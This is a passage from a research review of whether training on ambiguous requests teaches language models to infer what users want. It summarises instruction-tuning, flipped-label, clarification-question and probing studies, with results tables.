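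In both studies, the new tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, allowed the two distributions to differ. Their formula for the error on test tasks is

$$\text{error}=e_{\text{scalar}}+\langle C_{\text{test}},\mathcal K\rangle$$

*C*<sub>test</sub> describes how much the test tasks vary in each direction. 𝒦 depends mainly on the training tasks and is largest in the directions where they varied least. Letey and colleagues proved this ordering when training data is plentiful and conjecture that it holds generally. The second term is therefore large when test tasks differ from one another in ways that training tasks rarely did. The first term depends on the amount of data and the overall size of the variation, but not on whether training and test tasks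 vary in the same directions.

The formula implies that more training tasks reduce the error when training and test tasks vary in similar ways, but can increase it when they vary in different ways. In an ordinary two-layer transformer, the second term predicted which test distributions would be harder, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Two simpler measures of the match between training and test tasks had rank correlations of 0.98 and 0.96, so the general point doesn't depend on this exact formula.

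By analogy, training on users who disagree about what counts as an old file might not help a model much with users who disagree about which folder to clean, and might even make it worse with them. Matching the training mix to the expected mix of users isn't always best either. Letey and colleagues found that concentrating the training mix more on the main directions than the test mix could lower the error when there were few training tasks, although too much concentration raised it again. The advantage faded as the number of tasks grew.

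These results are a limited guide to language models. In linear regression every task has the same form, a researcher can count the tasks exactly, and each prompt contains several examples of the goal. Nobody knows how to count the tasks in a collection of text, as Raventós and colleagues acknowledge, so a developer can't use the threshold of 16,384 to 32,768 tasks to decide how many hidden goals to include. Their networks also started from scratch, while a developer who trains on underspecified requests starts with a model that has already learned from an enormous range of text. Nobody tested whether a network trained on straight lines could learn curves, which would be closer to a new kind of missing information. The difference between adding requests and adding goals probably does carry over to language models.

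### Instruction tuning and the meaning of instructions

Experiments on language models, most of them from 2021 to 2023, provide more direct evidence. Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on many tasks, each introduced by a written instruction. It made models much better at tasks they had not been trained on, and many researchers concluded that models had learned to follow instructions. Several teams tested this by damaging the instructions or examples, which should lower a model's performance if it uses them to work out what someone wants.

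Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, wrote more than 30 templates for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Some templates described the task properly. Others asked about something else, such as whether the text was sports news, or inserted an irrelevant remark about boiling bonito flakes. Models given between 4 and 256 examples in each template learned just as fast with irrelevant remarks as with proper instructions. This was true even of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and received its examples in the prompt.

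The best result came from T0++, a model instruction-tuned on an especially large set of tasks. Without any examples, it did better overall with proper instructions than with irrelevant or misleading ones. But it scored 78% with the template "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with one of the proper instructions. A model that answered that question correctly would have said yes every time, since all the sentences were grammatical, and would have scored 52.7%.

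In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) gave people similar templates. When the instruction was irrelevant, people also tended to judge whether the second sentence followed from the first. When it was a remark about Middle English, people scored 79% and T0++ scored 83%. Falling back on a likely task is thus a reasonable response to an uninformative instruction, which makes the 2021 finding much weaker as evidence.

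When instructions were misleading, people did the task that the instruction named, but T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tended to judge whether one sentence followed from the other anyway. GPT-4 was generally closer to people, though its results varied a lot between templates. Acting on a different expectation despite clear evidence of what the person wanted is the more serious failure for intent inference. A skewed mix of training tasks can't fully explain it, since T0++ wasn't trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The pair of sentences may itself have been the cue.

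### Examples with the wrong labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested examples rather than instructions. They gave six models prompts containing 16 labelled examples, using up to 26 datasets, and then replaced the correct labels with random ones. Performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points. The models benefited from seeing the format, the possible labels and the kind of text involved, but made little use of which label went with which text.

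MetaICL, one of the six, is especially relevant because its developers had meta-trained it to learn from examples in a prompt. Random labels lowered its performance by only 0.1 to 0.9 points. In one set-up, it kept 95% of the benefit of examples in classification tasks even when the examples were random sentences with random labels. Min and colleagues suggest that meta-training makes a model more likely to use the simplest features of the examples, such as their format, and ignore the rest.

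This is a problem for the general-skill position, which assumes that meta-training teaches inference from evidence. Whether it does probably depends largely on the labels. When they are words such as "positive" and "negative", a model can recognise the task without checking which label each review has, so training doesn't require it to use the pairings. AmbiBench prevented this shortcut by using the letters X and Y as labels.

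*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) supports this explanation. The researchers trained models on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels, so the pairing of inputs with labels was the main evidence of the task. They then tested the models on flipped labels, where positive reviews are labeled "negative" and vice versa. Although their training data contained no flipped labels, the symbol-tuned models followed them much better than ordinary instruction-tuned models did. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't inevitably teach shortcuts, but it may do so when the training data lets a model succeed by using them.

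Later work also showed that the finding about random labels was less general than it had seemed. In *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023), random labels significantly reduced performance on almost every dataset when the examples were chosen to resemble the test question.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of scale by flipping the labels on the examples in the prompt. They scored answers against the true labels, so a model that follows the flipped examples should fall well below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which had also been the best model on AmbiBench, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, while small models barely changed their answers. Size can't be the only cause of this difference, because the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 fell only to chance.

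In the same study, instruction tuning improved the ability of Google's PaLM models to learn from examples, but it also made them rely more on the usual meanings of words when the examples conflicted with those meanings. With meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", the instruction-tuned models did better than the originals, by 9.6 points at the smallest size. With flipped labels, the original models' accuracy fell as low as 31% because they followed the examples, but the instruction-tuned versions didn't fall below the level of guessing.

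### Training without the meaning

Those tests mostly damaged the prompts that models received after training, but Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, damaged the training data itself. They fine-tuned a 770-million-parameter version of Google's T5 model on 756 tasks and tested it on 119 others. In one version, they removed the meaning from every task definition, leaving only the list of possible labels for classification tasks and nothing for most others. A model trained and tested on these stripped definitions did almost as well as one given the full text.

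Another version kept the definitions intact but used examples with the right kind of input and output, where the output was incorrect for that input. With up to 50 training items per task, these examples worked almost as well as correct ones, and with 200 the correct ones worked slightly better.

After fine-tuning on one item per task, T5 did about as well on the classification items as random guessing. Its accuracy rose from 12.8% to about 43%, while choosing at random from the valid labels scored 42.6%. Most of the improvement came from learning to answer in the right format, since the share of answers that were valid labels rose from 27% to 97%. With 200 items per task, accuracy reached 52%, so the model did learn something beyond format.

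A larger model gave a similar result. LLaMA, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, scored 59.2% on classification after training with full definitions and 56.6% after training with stripped ones. Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that its developers had trained on a wide variety of instructions, was the exception. When Kung and Peng tested it without further training, stripping the definitions lowered its score on text-generation tasks, which measures overlap with a reference answer, from 44.4 to 34.8, so Alpaca evidently used what the definitions said. Kung and Peng note that they tested no models with more than 7 billion parameters and none trained on human feedback.

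Their experiment shows that a gain on new tasks can come almost entirely from format. It doesn't show that the models couldn't understand instructions, because fine-tuning may only have brought out an ability they already had. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024), models began following instructions after training on responses alone.

### Retests from 2025

In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) repeated part of this work with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. They damaged instructions by deleting, shuffling, replacing, inserting or misspelling words. The 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 78.6% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, after training on only damaged instructions, and 78.1% after training on clean ones. Training on damaged instructions also made this model slightly better at handling them. When the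 test instructions were damaged, it scored 72.8% after that training and 71.4% after training on clean instructions.

In a separate experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama solved 55.8% of a set of school maths problems with no instruction tuning, 56% after training on clean instructions, and 58% after training on completely shuffled ones. Because the model did about as well without instruction tuning, the benchmark measures little of what the instructions taught. The test prompts also included worked examples, which could have shown the model what to do.

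Alajrami and colleagues also give a few individual answers from the 70-billion-parameter model trained on damaged instructions. The model correctly answered a misspelled question about which sentence had the correct adjective order, but got a similar question wrong when the words "sentence" and "order" were missing. This is only an illustration, but the second question is closer to an underspecified request, and training on instructions with missing words hadn't taught the model to fill the gap.

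Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, retested flipped labels on eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. With eight correctly labelled film reviews in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B classified 92.5% of new reviews correctly. With eight flipped ones, it scored 47.4%, whereas a model that had fully adopted the flipped rule would have scored under 10%. The flipped examples undermined the usual meaning of the labels without replacing it, much as a single deletion brought the clean-up model only to even odds. Wei and colleagues used 16 examples per label, so some of these models might have adopted the flipped rule with more examples. Neither retest included a frontier model, and the models in both are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

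### Predictions that separate the two positions

The two positions predict the same scores on new requests that resemble the training data, but different scores when a researcher changes one thing at a time.

| Change | If training taught a general skill | If training taught narrow patterns |
|---|---|---|
| New wording or format, same missing information | Most of the gain remains | Much of the gain disappears |
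| A different kind of missing information | Some gain remains | Little or no gain |
| A complete request in the style of the vague ones | The model acts | The model asks a question |
| A vague request in the style of the complete ones | The model uses the context or asks | The model acts on a default |
| More training requests, but no new hidden goals | Transfer holds steady or improves | Transfer gets worse |

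The first two rows test transfer. Supervised fine-tuning has already failed to transfer to a new dataset in text-to-SQL, the task of turning questions into database queries. That failure alone doesn't show which difference between the datasets caused it. To find out, a researcher would need to change the wording and the omitted information one at a time.

The third and fourth rows test surface cues directly. If a developer makes vague training requests by deleting phrases from complete ones, the vague requests will be shorter, and a model could learn to ask a question whenever a request is short. It would then ask about "Delete report_v1.txt", which is complete, and act without asking on a long, chatty message that never says which folder to clean.

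More evidence can also distinguish a skewed prior from reliance on a surface cue. If a model predicts the age rule because most training users followed it, a second or third deletion should change its prediction, at roughly the rate Bayes' rule implies. If it responds to message length, further deletions should make no difference. Correcting the prior requires training on a better mix of goals, while fixing the reliance on the cue requires requests in which the cue no longer predicts the answer.

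AmbiBench and the flight-recommendation study provide the strongest evidence for a general skill, but their test prompts left out the same kind of information as their training prompts, so neither study tested the case in the second row of the table.

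## The case that models can already infer intent and training changes how they act

A third position, which we call existing-ability, is that training on ordinary text has already taught models most of what they need to infer intent. On this view, a model acts too soon because its later training didn't teach it to notice when a request is missing information, ask for it and wait for the answer.

The simplest evidence for this is the gap Su and Cardie found between recognising an ambiguous question and asking about it. Agents show a similar gap. In five *AgentAbstain* cases that depended on an ambiguous verb, Liu and colleagues found that no model raised the ambiguity with the user. If the existing-ability position is right, models should infer intent well when they have the evidence and fail mainly when they have to collect it, and training should improve what they ask and when they stop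 more than what they can infer.

### Inference before ambiguity training

Commercial models are a poor test of what models can do without ambiguity training, because their developers don't publish the training data and it may include ambiguous tasks, as Tamkin and colleagues suspected of text-davinci-002. With some open models, researchers can test saved copies from each stage of training. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, using 1,300 items about what a speaker means. In one, someone asks a colleague "Are you going to the gym?" and the colleague replies "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The model had to explain what the speaker intended and why they might prefer that reply to a plainer one. GPT-4.1 then scored the explanation out of ten against a reference.

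Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored about 6 straight after pretraining, and models generally scored 8 or more after supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Pretraining therefore supplies much of the ability, as Xie and colleagues' theory would predict, but ordinary later training seems to add to it. How much it adds is uncertain, because later training also teaches models to write clear explanations and GPT-4o wrote the references, so part of the gain may be style. The items also test implied meaning in complete replies, which is easier to infer than something the speaker left out.

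### A speaker who relies on context and one who doesn't

In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) had models build structures from coloured blocks on a grid, following instructions that left out necessary details. For example, after an instruction to stack three green blocks, the next might be "Build a yellow stack to the right of the green one." The second instruction doesn't give a height, and the natural assumption is that the yellow stack should also be three blocks high.

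In each session, each of two speakers gave 20 instructions, 12 of which left out a colour or a number. The natural assumption about the missing detail was always right for "Pragmatic Pia" but right only four times out of 12 for "Literal Lisa". After each attempt, the model saw the structure that the speaker had wanted, so it could learn how far to rely on that assumption with each speaker.

Without examples or guidance, GPT-5.1 made the natural assumption with Pia in 98% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 in 92% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 89%. The models also rated their confidence on a four-point scale. When instructions had gaps, GPT-5.1's ratings were 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia, Gemini's were 0.28 lower and Claude's 0.1 lower. When instructions were complete, the ratings didn't depend on the speaker.

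In a second version, a model could ask one question per instruction. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one cost 10, and a question cost 5. If the natural assumption is right with probability *p*, acting on it earns on average

$$10p-10(1-p)=20p-10$$

Asking and then building correctly scores 10 − 5 = 5, so asking is the better choice when *p* is below 0.75. *p* is 1 for Pia and one third for Lisa, so a model that understood both speakers would ask about every gap in Lisa's instructions and none in Pia's.

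| Model | Questions to Pia (12 gaps) | Questions to Lisa (12 gaps) | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4% |

On the 24 instructions with gaps, a perfect builder who knew both speakers would earn 180 points, one who always asked would earn 120, and one who never asked would earn 80. GPT-5.1 behaved like the builder who never asked, and Gemini like the one who always asked. Human participants who asked at least one question asked on 37% of Lisa's instructions and 28% of Pia's, even though nobody answered their questions.

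GPT-5.1 fits well with the view that models can already infer intent, because it lost the most confidence in Lisa but still asked her no questions. Claude fits less well. Its confidence barely changed, so it may never have inferred how the speakers differed. When Bila and colleagues asked the models to compare the speakers, the models tended to say that Lisa left out more information, although both had left out the same amount. They detected a problem but misjudged its cause, so both their inference and their habits were at fault.

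The choice of models also favours the view that models can already infer intent. Bila and colleagues picked models whose confidence had responded to ambiguity in a pilot, and dropped Llama 3 70B and Grok 4.1, which were confident throughout. The sample is small, with 168 questions across all three models.

### Recovering a task through conversation

*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test of whether models can find out what someone wants. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard mathematical model of acting when part of the situation is hidden.) The test used complete task descriptions from three benchmarks, which cover shopping, professional work and command-line programming. A language model rewrote each one as an opening request at three levels of detail. For a toy excavator, the abstract request was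 "I need something to keep him busy", and the concrete one mentioned a small child who loves big construction vehicles.

The assistant then talked to a simulated user for up to 15 turns and chose when to stop and begin the task. The user answered only what the assistant asked. The user's wishes became more specific only as relevant details came up, so the assistant had to ask useful questions to learn much about them.

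After each turn, in a separate thread, the assistant ranked 15 candidate tasks, which were the true one and 14 similar ones. The main measure is how often the true task came first when the assistant decided to begin. Guessing would score 6.7%. Dai and colleagues also used the normalised rank *r*, which is 1 when the true task comes first and 0 when it comes last, and a reward that subtracts a small cost for each of the *T* turns:

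$$r=1-\frac{\text{rank}-1}{14},\qquad \text{reward}=1.5\,r-0.02\,T$$

The table gives the average percentage of tasks that 14 models identified.

| Domain | Abstract request | Moderate request | Concrete request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 22.0 | 24.3 | 27.9 |
| Professional work | 27.6 | 38.7 | 88.0 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 41.5 | 78.1 |

In professional work and programming, the models usually picked the right task once the user had described it, but they did much worse when they had to draw the description out of the user. Shopping was hard at every level, probably because the candidates were real listings for similar products, which can differ in details that users don't mention even in a concrete request.

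Some models began the task after very little conversation. With abstract requests, GPT-5.4 began after about two turns or fewer in every domain, while Qwen3.5-9B took between 6.4 and 8.5 turns. Even with longer conversations, Qwen3.5-9B identified only 15.8% of the products on abstract shopping requests, compared with 12.9% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 doesn't always start early, since it averaged more than ten turns in a separate shopping test with concrete requests. Dai and colleagues ran all the models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so the models may be capable of more than they showed in these tests.

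### Giving models a person's conversation

Dai and colleagues then asked 50 people to play the assistant for one session each. The sessions covered five products and began with concrete requests. The people put the right product first 48.0% of the time. The best model, GLM-5.1, did so 36.9% of the time on the same products, and the median model about 25%.

When the models read the people's conversations and ranked the products themselves, the median rose to 49.5%, and eight of the 14 models did better than the people. Dai and colleagues conclude that people had the advantage because they communicated better, and that inference isn't the bottleneck. This is direct evidence for the existing-ability position, because the models stayed the same and only the conversations changed.

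But asking good questions also takes inference, because a question's value depends on which goals are likely. A model that can't think of what "something to keep him busy" might mean can't ask a useful question about it, even if it could pick out the excavator after reading someone else's conversation. The experiment shows that models can draw the right conclusion from good evidence, but not why they fail to collect it.

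The human advantage is also less certain than it looks from the headline figures. The standard errors are 7.1 points for people and 6.0 for GLM-5.1, so the 11-point gap between them is only about 1.2 times its standard error. The gap between people and the median model is larger, but it depends on just five products. About half the models found the right dog treats every time, while people found them in 67% of sessions, but almost no model ever found the right travel mug.

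People scored lowest on the reward measure, at 0.64, while the models scored between 0.70 and 1.10. The penalty for turns can't exceed 0.30, so long conversations don't fully explain the gap between people and the best models. People put the right product first more often than the models did, but they must have ranked it lower when they missed it. That may be because few people would carefully rank 14 products they had already ruled out.

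### Signals of missing information inside models

If models notice missing information but don't mention it, their activations should show that they noticed. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, looked for this in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their probes distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones with 91–97% accuracy. A few neurons, and sometimes only one, carried most of the signal. Changing the activity of those neurons shifted the models from answering ambiguous questions towards declining or asking for clarification.

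However, the ambiguous questions lacked details such as a time or place, so a neuron could separate the two groups by responding to such details. The researchers also measured the change in behaviour on ambiguous questions that the models had previously answered, which doesn't show whether the altered models would still answer clear ones. The models may have become more reluctant to answer any question without getting better at judging when to ask.

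Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested how general such signals are. They report AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen unanswerable item higher than a randomly chosen answerable one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means guessing, and anything lower means the probe tends to score answerable items higher.

The experiments covered six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters and three kinds of unanswerable question. Some were maths problems with a missing quantity, which are the closest of the three to underspecified requests. Others asked about a passage that doesn't contain the answer. The rest were questions nobody knows the answer to, such as "Did we invent math or discover it?" Each kind had two datasets, so a probe trained on one dataset could be tested on the other dataset of the same kind or on a different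 kind.

| Training data for the probe | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any dataset | The same dataset | 0.94–0.98 |
| One maths dataset | The other maths dataset | 0.77–0.97 |
| One passage dataset | The other passage dataset | 0.77–0.90 |
| Maths or passages | The other of these two kinds | 0.66–0.94 |
| Questions nobody can answer | Maths | 0.46–0.57 |

The results in the fourth row depend heavily on which layer of the network the probe reads. With another reasonable choice of layer, some of them fell as low as 0.38. The last row could mean that models represent unknowable answers separately from missing quantities, but the wording of the datasets may also explain it. The answerable and unanswerable questions came from different sources and used different words. When the researchers removed the part of the signal that vocabulary could predict, transfer to maths improved. They consider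 the question unresolved.

The probes did worse in dialogue. Kamiński and colleagues built 423 conversations in which the user reveals a task one fact at a time, and labelled each turn by whether the model had enough information to finish the task. Most probes trained on single questions scored between 0.20 and 0.55 at the layers where they had worked best before. They also signalled that the model had enough information one or two turns too early in 74–98% of conversations.

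Probes trained on the conversations themselves scored about 0.93, but much of this was because later turns are more likely to be complete. Among conversations at the same turn, they averaged 0.79 to 0.81. A bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words the user has typed and ignores their order, scored 0.79. The dialogue probes may therefore detect little more than a surface cue. But on the maths datasets, the probes did far better than the bag-of-words classifier.

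This limits the case that models can already infer intent. Models carry a usable signal that a maths problem is missing a quantity, but the probes didn't detect a general signal of whether a model has enough information to act.

### Knowing when to ask and using the answer

Kamiński and colleagues also used the dialogue probe to decide when a model should ask. Whenever the probe estimated at least a 50% chance that information was missing, they added a prompt instructing the model to ask one question. A simulated user then answered from the facts it had not yet revealed. The table shows the percentage of conversations that ended with a correct result for each of four models.

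| Method | Qwen3.5 9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 76.4 | 59.8 | 50.6 | 81.1 |
| Prompt to ask when unsure | 75.9 | 81.1 | 45.9 | 76.6 |
| Probe decides when to ask | 69.3 | 68.1 | 58.4 | 85.3 |
| True labels decide when to ask | 72.1 | 68.1 | 66.0 | 86.1 |
| Recap of the user's messages before answering | 83.7 | 82.5 | 63.1 | 85.6 |

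When the probe triggered a question, information was missing 74–88% of the time, compared with 54–58% for questions at random turns. But the probe clearly improved results in only two models and made Qwen worse. Replacing the probe with perfect detection, based on the true labels, never added more than eight points and still left Qwen below its unaided score. Kamiński and colleagues conclude that the remaining gap lies mostly in how models use a clarification, not in detecting that they need one. The recap's success fits this conclusion, because the recap adds no information and only helps the model combine what the user has already said.

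One conversation shows why missed detections do so little harm. A baker has made six trays of muffins and wants to know how much selling them will raise. Qwen asks how many muffins each tray holds (12) and what each one costs ($2). The probe fails to detect that a fact is still missing, and Qwen answers $144. The user then mentions donating a quarter of the muffins, and Qwen corrects its answer to $108.

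The model could revise its answer without harm because the user supplied the missing fact anyway. An agent that had deleted the wrong files couldn't recover this way. Detecting missing information may therefore matter much more in tasks with permanent consequences than it did in this benchmark.

The data-science tasks in *Ambig-DS* suggest the opposite. In one set, the agent had to predict one of two columns with uninformative names, and the data didn't show which one the user meant. GPT-5.4 chose the intended column in 27% of tasks when it couldn't ask the user, and in 71% when it could ask one question. Gemini 3 Flash went from 43% to 96%, so both agents used the answer well once they had it.

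The models were worse at deciding when to ask. A prompt that encouraged questions led to many needless ones on complete tasks, often about style. A prompt that discouraged questions led to too few, and GPT-5.4 never asked when a task left out the scoring rule. But with the same prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about the unclear column in 94% of tasks and asked nothing when the column was clear.

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this disagreement. In *Ambig-DS*, one answer settles one choice before the work begins, while in the dialogues a model must combine several facts, sometimes after it has already answered. Most of the *Ambig-DS* agents also used much stronger models than the dialogues did.

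Both studies fit poorly with the idea that models lack only the habit of asking. If models already knew when to ask, a simple instruction to do so should be enough. In *Ambig-DS*, the prompts changed how often models asked but didn't reliably make them ask when they needed to. In the dialogues, the prompt to ask when unsure helped Granite a great deal and hurt the other three models. Some models may still need to learn how to tell a complete request from an incomplete one.

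### What training changed

Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to find out what shoppers want. The training conversations began with concrete requests, while the test conversations, of which there were about 300, began with abstract ones. For SFT, the model imitated 500 conversations, each the best of five attempts. For RL, a frozen copy of the model read each conversation and ranked the products. The reward was higher when this copy ranked the true product higher, and the model lost points if it used all 15 turns without deciding. RL therefore rewarded the model for drawing out useful information and stopping in time, which is a fairly direct way to train behaviour rather than inference.

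The results in the table are percentages, except in the last row. An answer counts as confident if the model's probabilities for the 15 products were more concentrated than in the median conversation.

| Outcome | Before training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True product ranked first | 15.2 | 19.6 | 23.6 |
| Confident and right | 11.0 | 9.0 | 16.9 |
| Unsure and right | 4.0 | 10.6 | 6.7 |
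| Confident and wrong | 53.0 | 30.9 | 18.8 |
| Unsure and wrong | 32.0 | 49.5 | 57.5 |
| Average number of turns | 8.9 | 7.2 | 7.9 |

The RL gain of 8.4 points is three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The SFT gain of 4.4 points is only 1.6 times its standard error. RL also cut confident wrong answers from 53.0% to 18.8%, but most of these became unsure wrong answers, and the trained model still usually failed to identify the product. This is roughly what the existing-ability position predicts, because training changed how the model handled uncertainty more than how often it found the answer.

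There is less evidence that the model learned to ask better questions. Dai and colleagues measured how much each conversation reduced the model's uncertainty, on a scale from 0 to 1. The reduction was 0.29 before training, 0.15 after RL and 0.04 after SFT. Better questions should have made the reduction larger, although much of the reduction before training was misplaced certainty. On the five products that people had tried, the model scored 26.6% before training, 27.5% after RL and 22.5% after SFT. Testing the model without letting it ask questions would help show whether it learned to ask better questions or to guess better. Pranav M R and colleagues ran such a comparison in image generation.

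Training might also create the habit of acting too soon. Su and Cardie suggest that human raters prefer direct answers, which teaches models to hide their doubts, but they didn't test this. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence. They replaced the task description in an agent's prompt with "xxxx", left everything else unchanged, and told the agent that it could ask for clarification. GPT-5.6-Sol still acted in 81% of responses in simulated household tasks, 37% in science tasks and 95% in online shopping. In the household tasks, it acted 99.7% of the time when the situation suggested an obvious next step and 28.9% when a choice remained open.

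The researchers then fine-tuned seven smaller models on recorded examples with complete task descriptions. As training continued, the models attended less to the words of the description and more to their current surroundings. When the researchers changed the task so that the recorded action was wrong, later versions of the models usually repeated that action more often than earlier versions. In most examples the surroundings already suggest the next step, so a model can imitate the example without checking the goal.

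This supports part of the existing-ability position, because training on complete requests weakened a check that the models had partly been making. Liu and colleagues also tested a possible remedy that doesn't require underspecified requests, a penalty that kept the models' predictions sensitive to a change of task. In Qwen3-8B, this raised average success on unfamiliar tasks from 42.5% to 47.6%.

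### What agreement across domains shows

In Dai and colleagues' tests, models that were good at recovering tasks in one domain tended to be good in the others. Dai and colleagues ranked the 14 models by normalised rank in each domain and calculated Kendall's *W*, which measures agreement between rankings and is 1 when they are all identical. *W* was 0.62, and it was still 0.58 after they removed the part of each model's score that was predictable from its ability to do fully specified tasks.

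These values sound higher than they are, because *W* isn't zero for unrelated rankings. With three rankings it averages one third by chance. The average correlation between pairs of rankings is easier to interpret, and for *m* rankings it is

$$\bar\rho=\frac{mW-1}{m-1}$$

With *m* = 3, a *W* of 0.62 corresponds to an average correlation of 0.43, and a *W* of 0.58 to one of 0.37. This agreement is moderate, though it would be unusual by chance (*p* = 0.006 and 0.017). It also depends partly on which models are sampled. The 14 models come from seven families, and when the researchers left out one family at a time, the first *W* fell as low as 0.43, an average correlation of about 0.15. The second never fell below 0.49.

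Even a moderate trait shared across domains counts against a strict version of the narrow-pattern position, in which success in each domain depends on patterns found only there. Domain knowledge also can't fully explain why some models handle underspecified tasks better than others. All 14 models scored between 81% and 88% on fully specified shopping tasks, but their normalised ranks on underspecified ones ranged from 0.28 to 0.81.

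The trait could come from pretraining, as the existing-ability position holds. It could equally come from developers training some models on ambiguous requests in many domains, which would favour the general-skill position. It might also partly reflect conversational style. Models stopped asking in almost the same order in every domain, with rank correlations of at least 0.92, and all three domains used the same kind of simulated user, so a style that suited this user would have helped in all of them.

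Agreement between models also doesn't show what would happen if a developer trained one of them. Students who do well in French often do well in physics too, but French lessons don't improve their physics. To test transfer, researchers would have to train a model to recover tasks in one domain and test it in another. Dai and colleagues trained and tested only on shopping, so their results don't show whether the model also got better at finding out what a programmer wants.

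## Whether the ambiguity itself is what does the teaching

Dai and colleagues' shopping assistant trained on incomplete requests and could question a user who knew which product was right. Either the missing information or the questioning could have taught it something. If the general-skill position is right, the missing information matters most, because it forces a model to infer the goal. If the existing-ability position is right, a model mainly needs practice at getting information from someone who has it, which complete requests could also provide. A team at Google DeepMind separated these two possible causes by training models on complete problems and testing them on incomplete ones.

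### The "lost in conversation" test

The incomplete problems came from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025), which divided 600 complete requests into short messages. In one request, a school maths problem, Jay wants 60 snowballs and can make 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes. The first message of the divided version asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages give the production rate, the target and the melting rate.

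A simulated user holds the full request and reveals at most one piece per turn. The conversation ends when the model gives a correct answer or the user has nothing left to reveal. For comparison, the model also gets the original request in a single message, and all the pieces together as a bulleted list.

Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were 39% lower on average when the request arrived in pieces. When models got the same pieces all at once in a bulleted list, they kept about 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The newest models tested were GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and current ones may do better.

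Laban and Hayashi ran each conversation ten times. A model's 90th-percentile score on a request fell by 16%, while the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. Models could often still solve the problem, but much less consistently. They tended to give a full answer too early, assume the missing details, and then keep that answer when new information contradicted it.

The test only partly measures intent inference. The user reveals the next piece whether or not the model asks for it, so a model can succeed just by waiting. An early answer also isn't always a mistake. If the user gives the rate and the target before mentioning the melting, the problem looks complete and three hours is a sensible answer, which the message about melting then changes to five. A model that handles this well has revised its answer, which is a different skill from noticing that information is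 missing.

### Training with a teacher who knows the answer

Psychologists use the term "social meta-learning" for how children learn to learn from other people. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (Cook, Antognini et al., 2026) turns this idea into a training method. A "student" model tries to solve a problem. If it fails, a "teacher" model comments on the attempt and the student tries again, for up to four turns. The teacher can be a frozen copy of the student because its advantage comes from information the student doesn't have, such as the solution to a maths problem or the results of running the student's code on test cases.

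Every problem statement was complete. The student lacked only what the teacher could tell it, mainly where its attempt had gone wrong.

The student, Google's Gemma 3 12B, trained on 2,000 competition maths problems from a collection called Omni-MATH. In the SFT version, Cook and colleagues generated dialogues, kept those that ended in a correct solution, and trained the student to imitate its own turns in them. In the RL version, the student produced eight dialogues per problem. Each dialogue earned a single reward *r*, for whether it reached a correct solution, and the training signal compared it with the other seven:

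$$A_k=\frac{r_k-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

Suppose two of the eight dialogues succeed and each earns 1. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so training reinforces everything the student wrote in the two successes with a weight of about 1.7 and discourages the failures with a weight of about 0.6. (The researchers also discounted rewards over turns by a factor of 0.7, which this example ignores.) Asking, waiting and using feedback earn no reward themselves, so the student learns them only if they lead to more correct solutions.

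The formula also shows why a teacher helps with hard problems. If the student can't solve a problem alone, all eight attempts earn zero and it learns nothing from them. With the teacher's hints, some dialogues succeed, and the student can learn from the difference in reward between those and the failed ones.

On new maths problems, RL worked better than SFT. The RL-trained student kept improving for up to ten turns, although its training dialogues stopped at four. A student trained by RL on single attempts, with four times as many attempts per problem, did about as well on the first turn but fell further behind with each later turn.

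### From maths to code and back

The improvement carried over to programming. On LiveCodeBench, a set of coding problems, the maths-trained student scored the same as the original model at first, then scored higher as the teacher commented on its test results. Training on code also helped students use feedback on maths.

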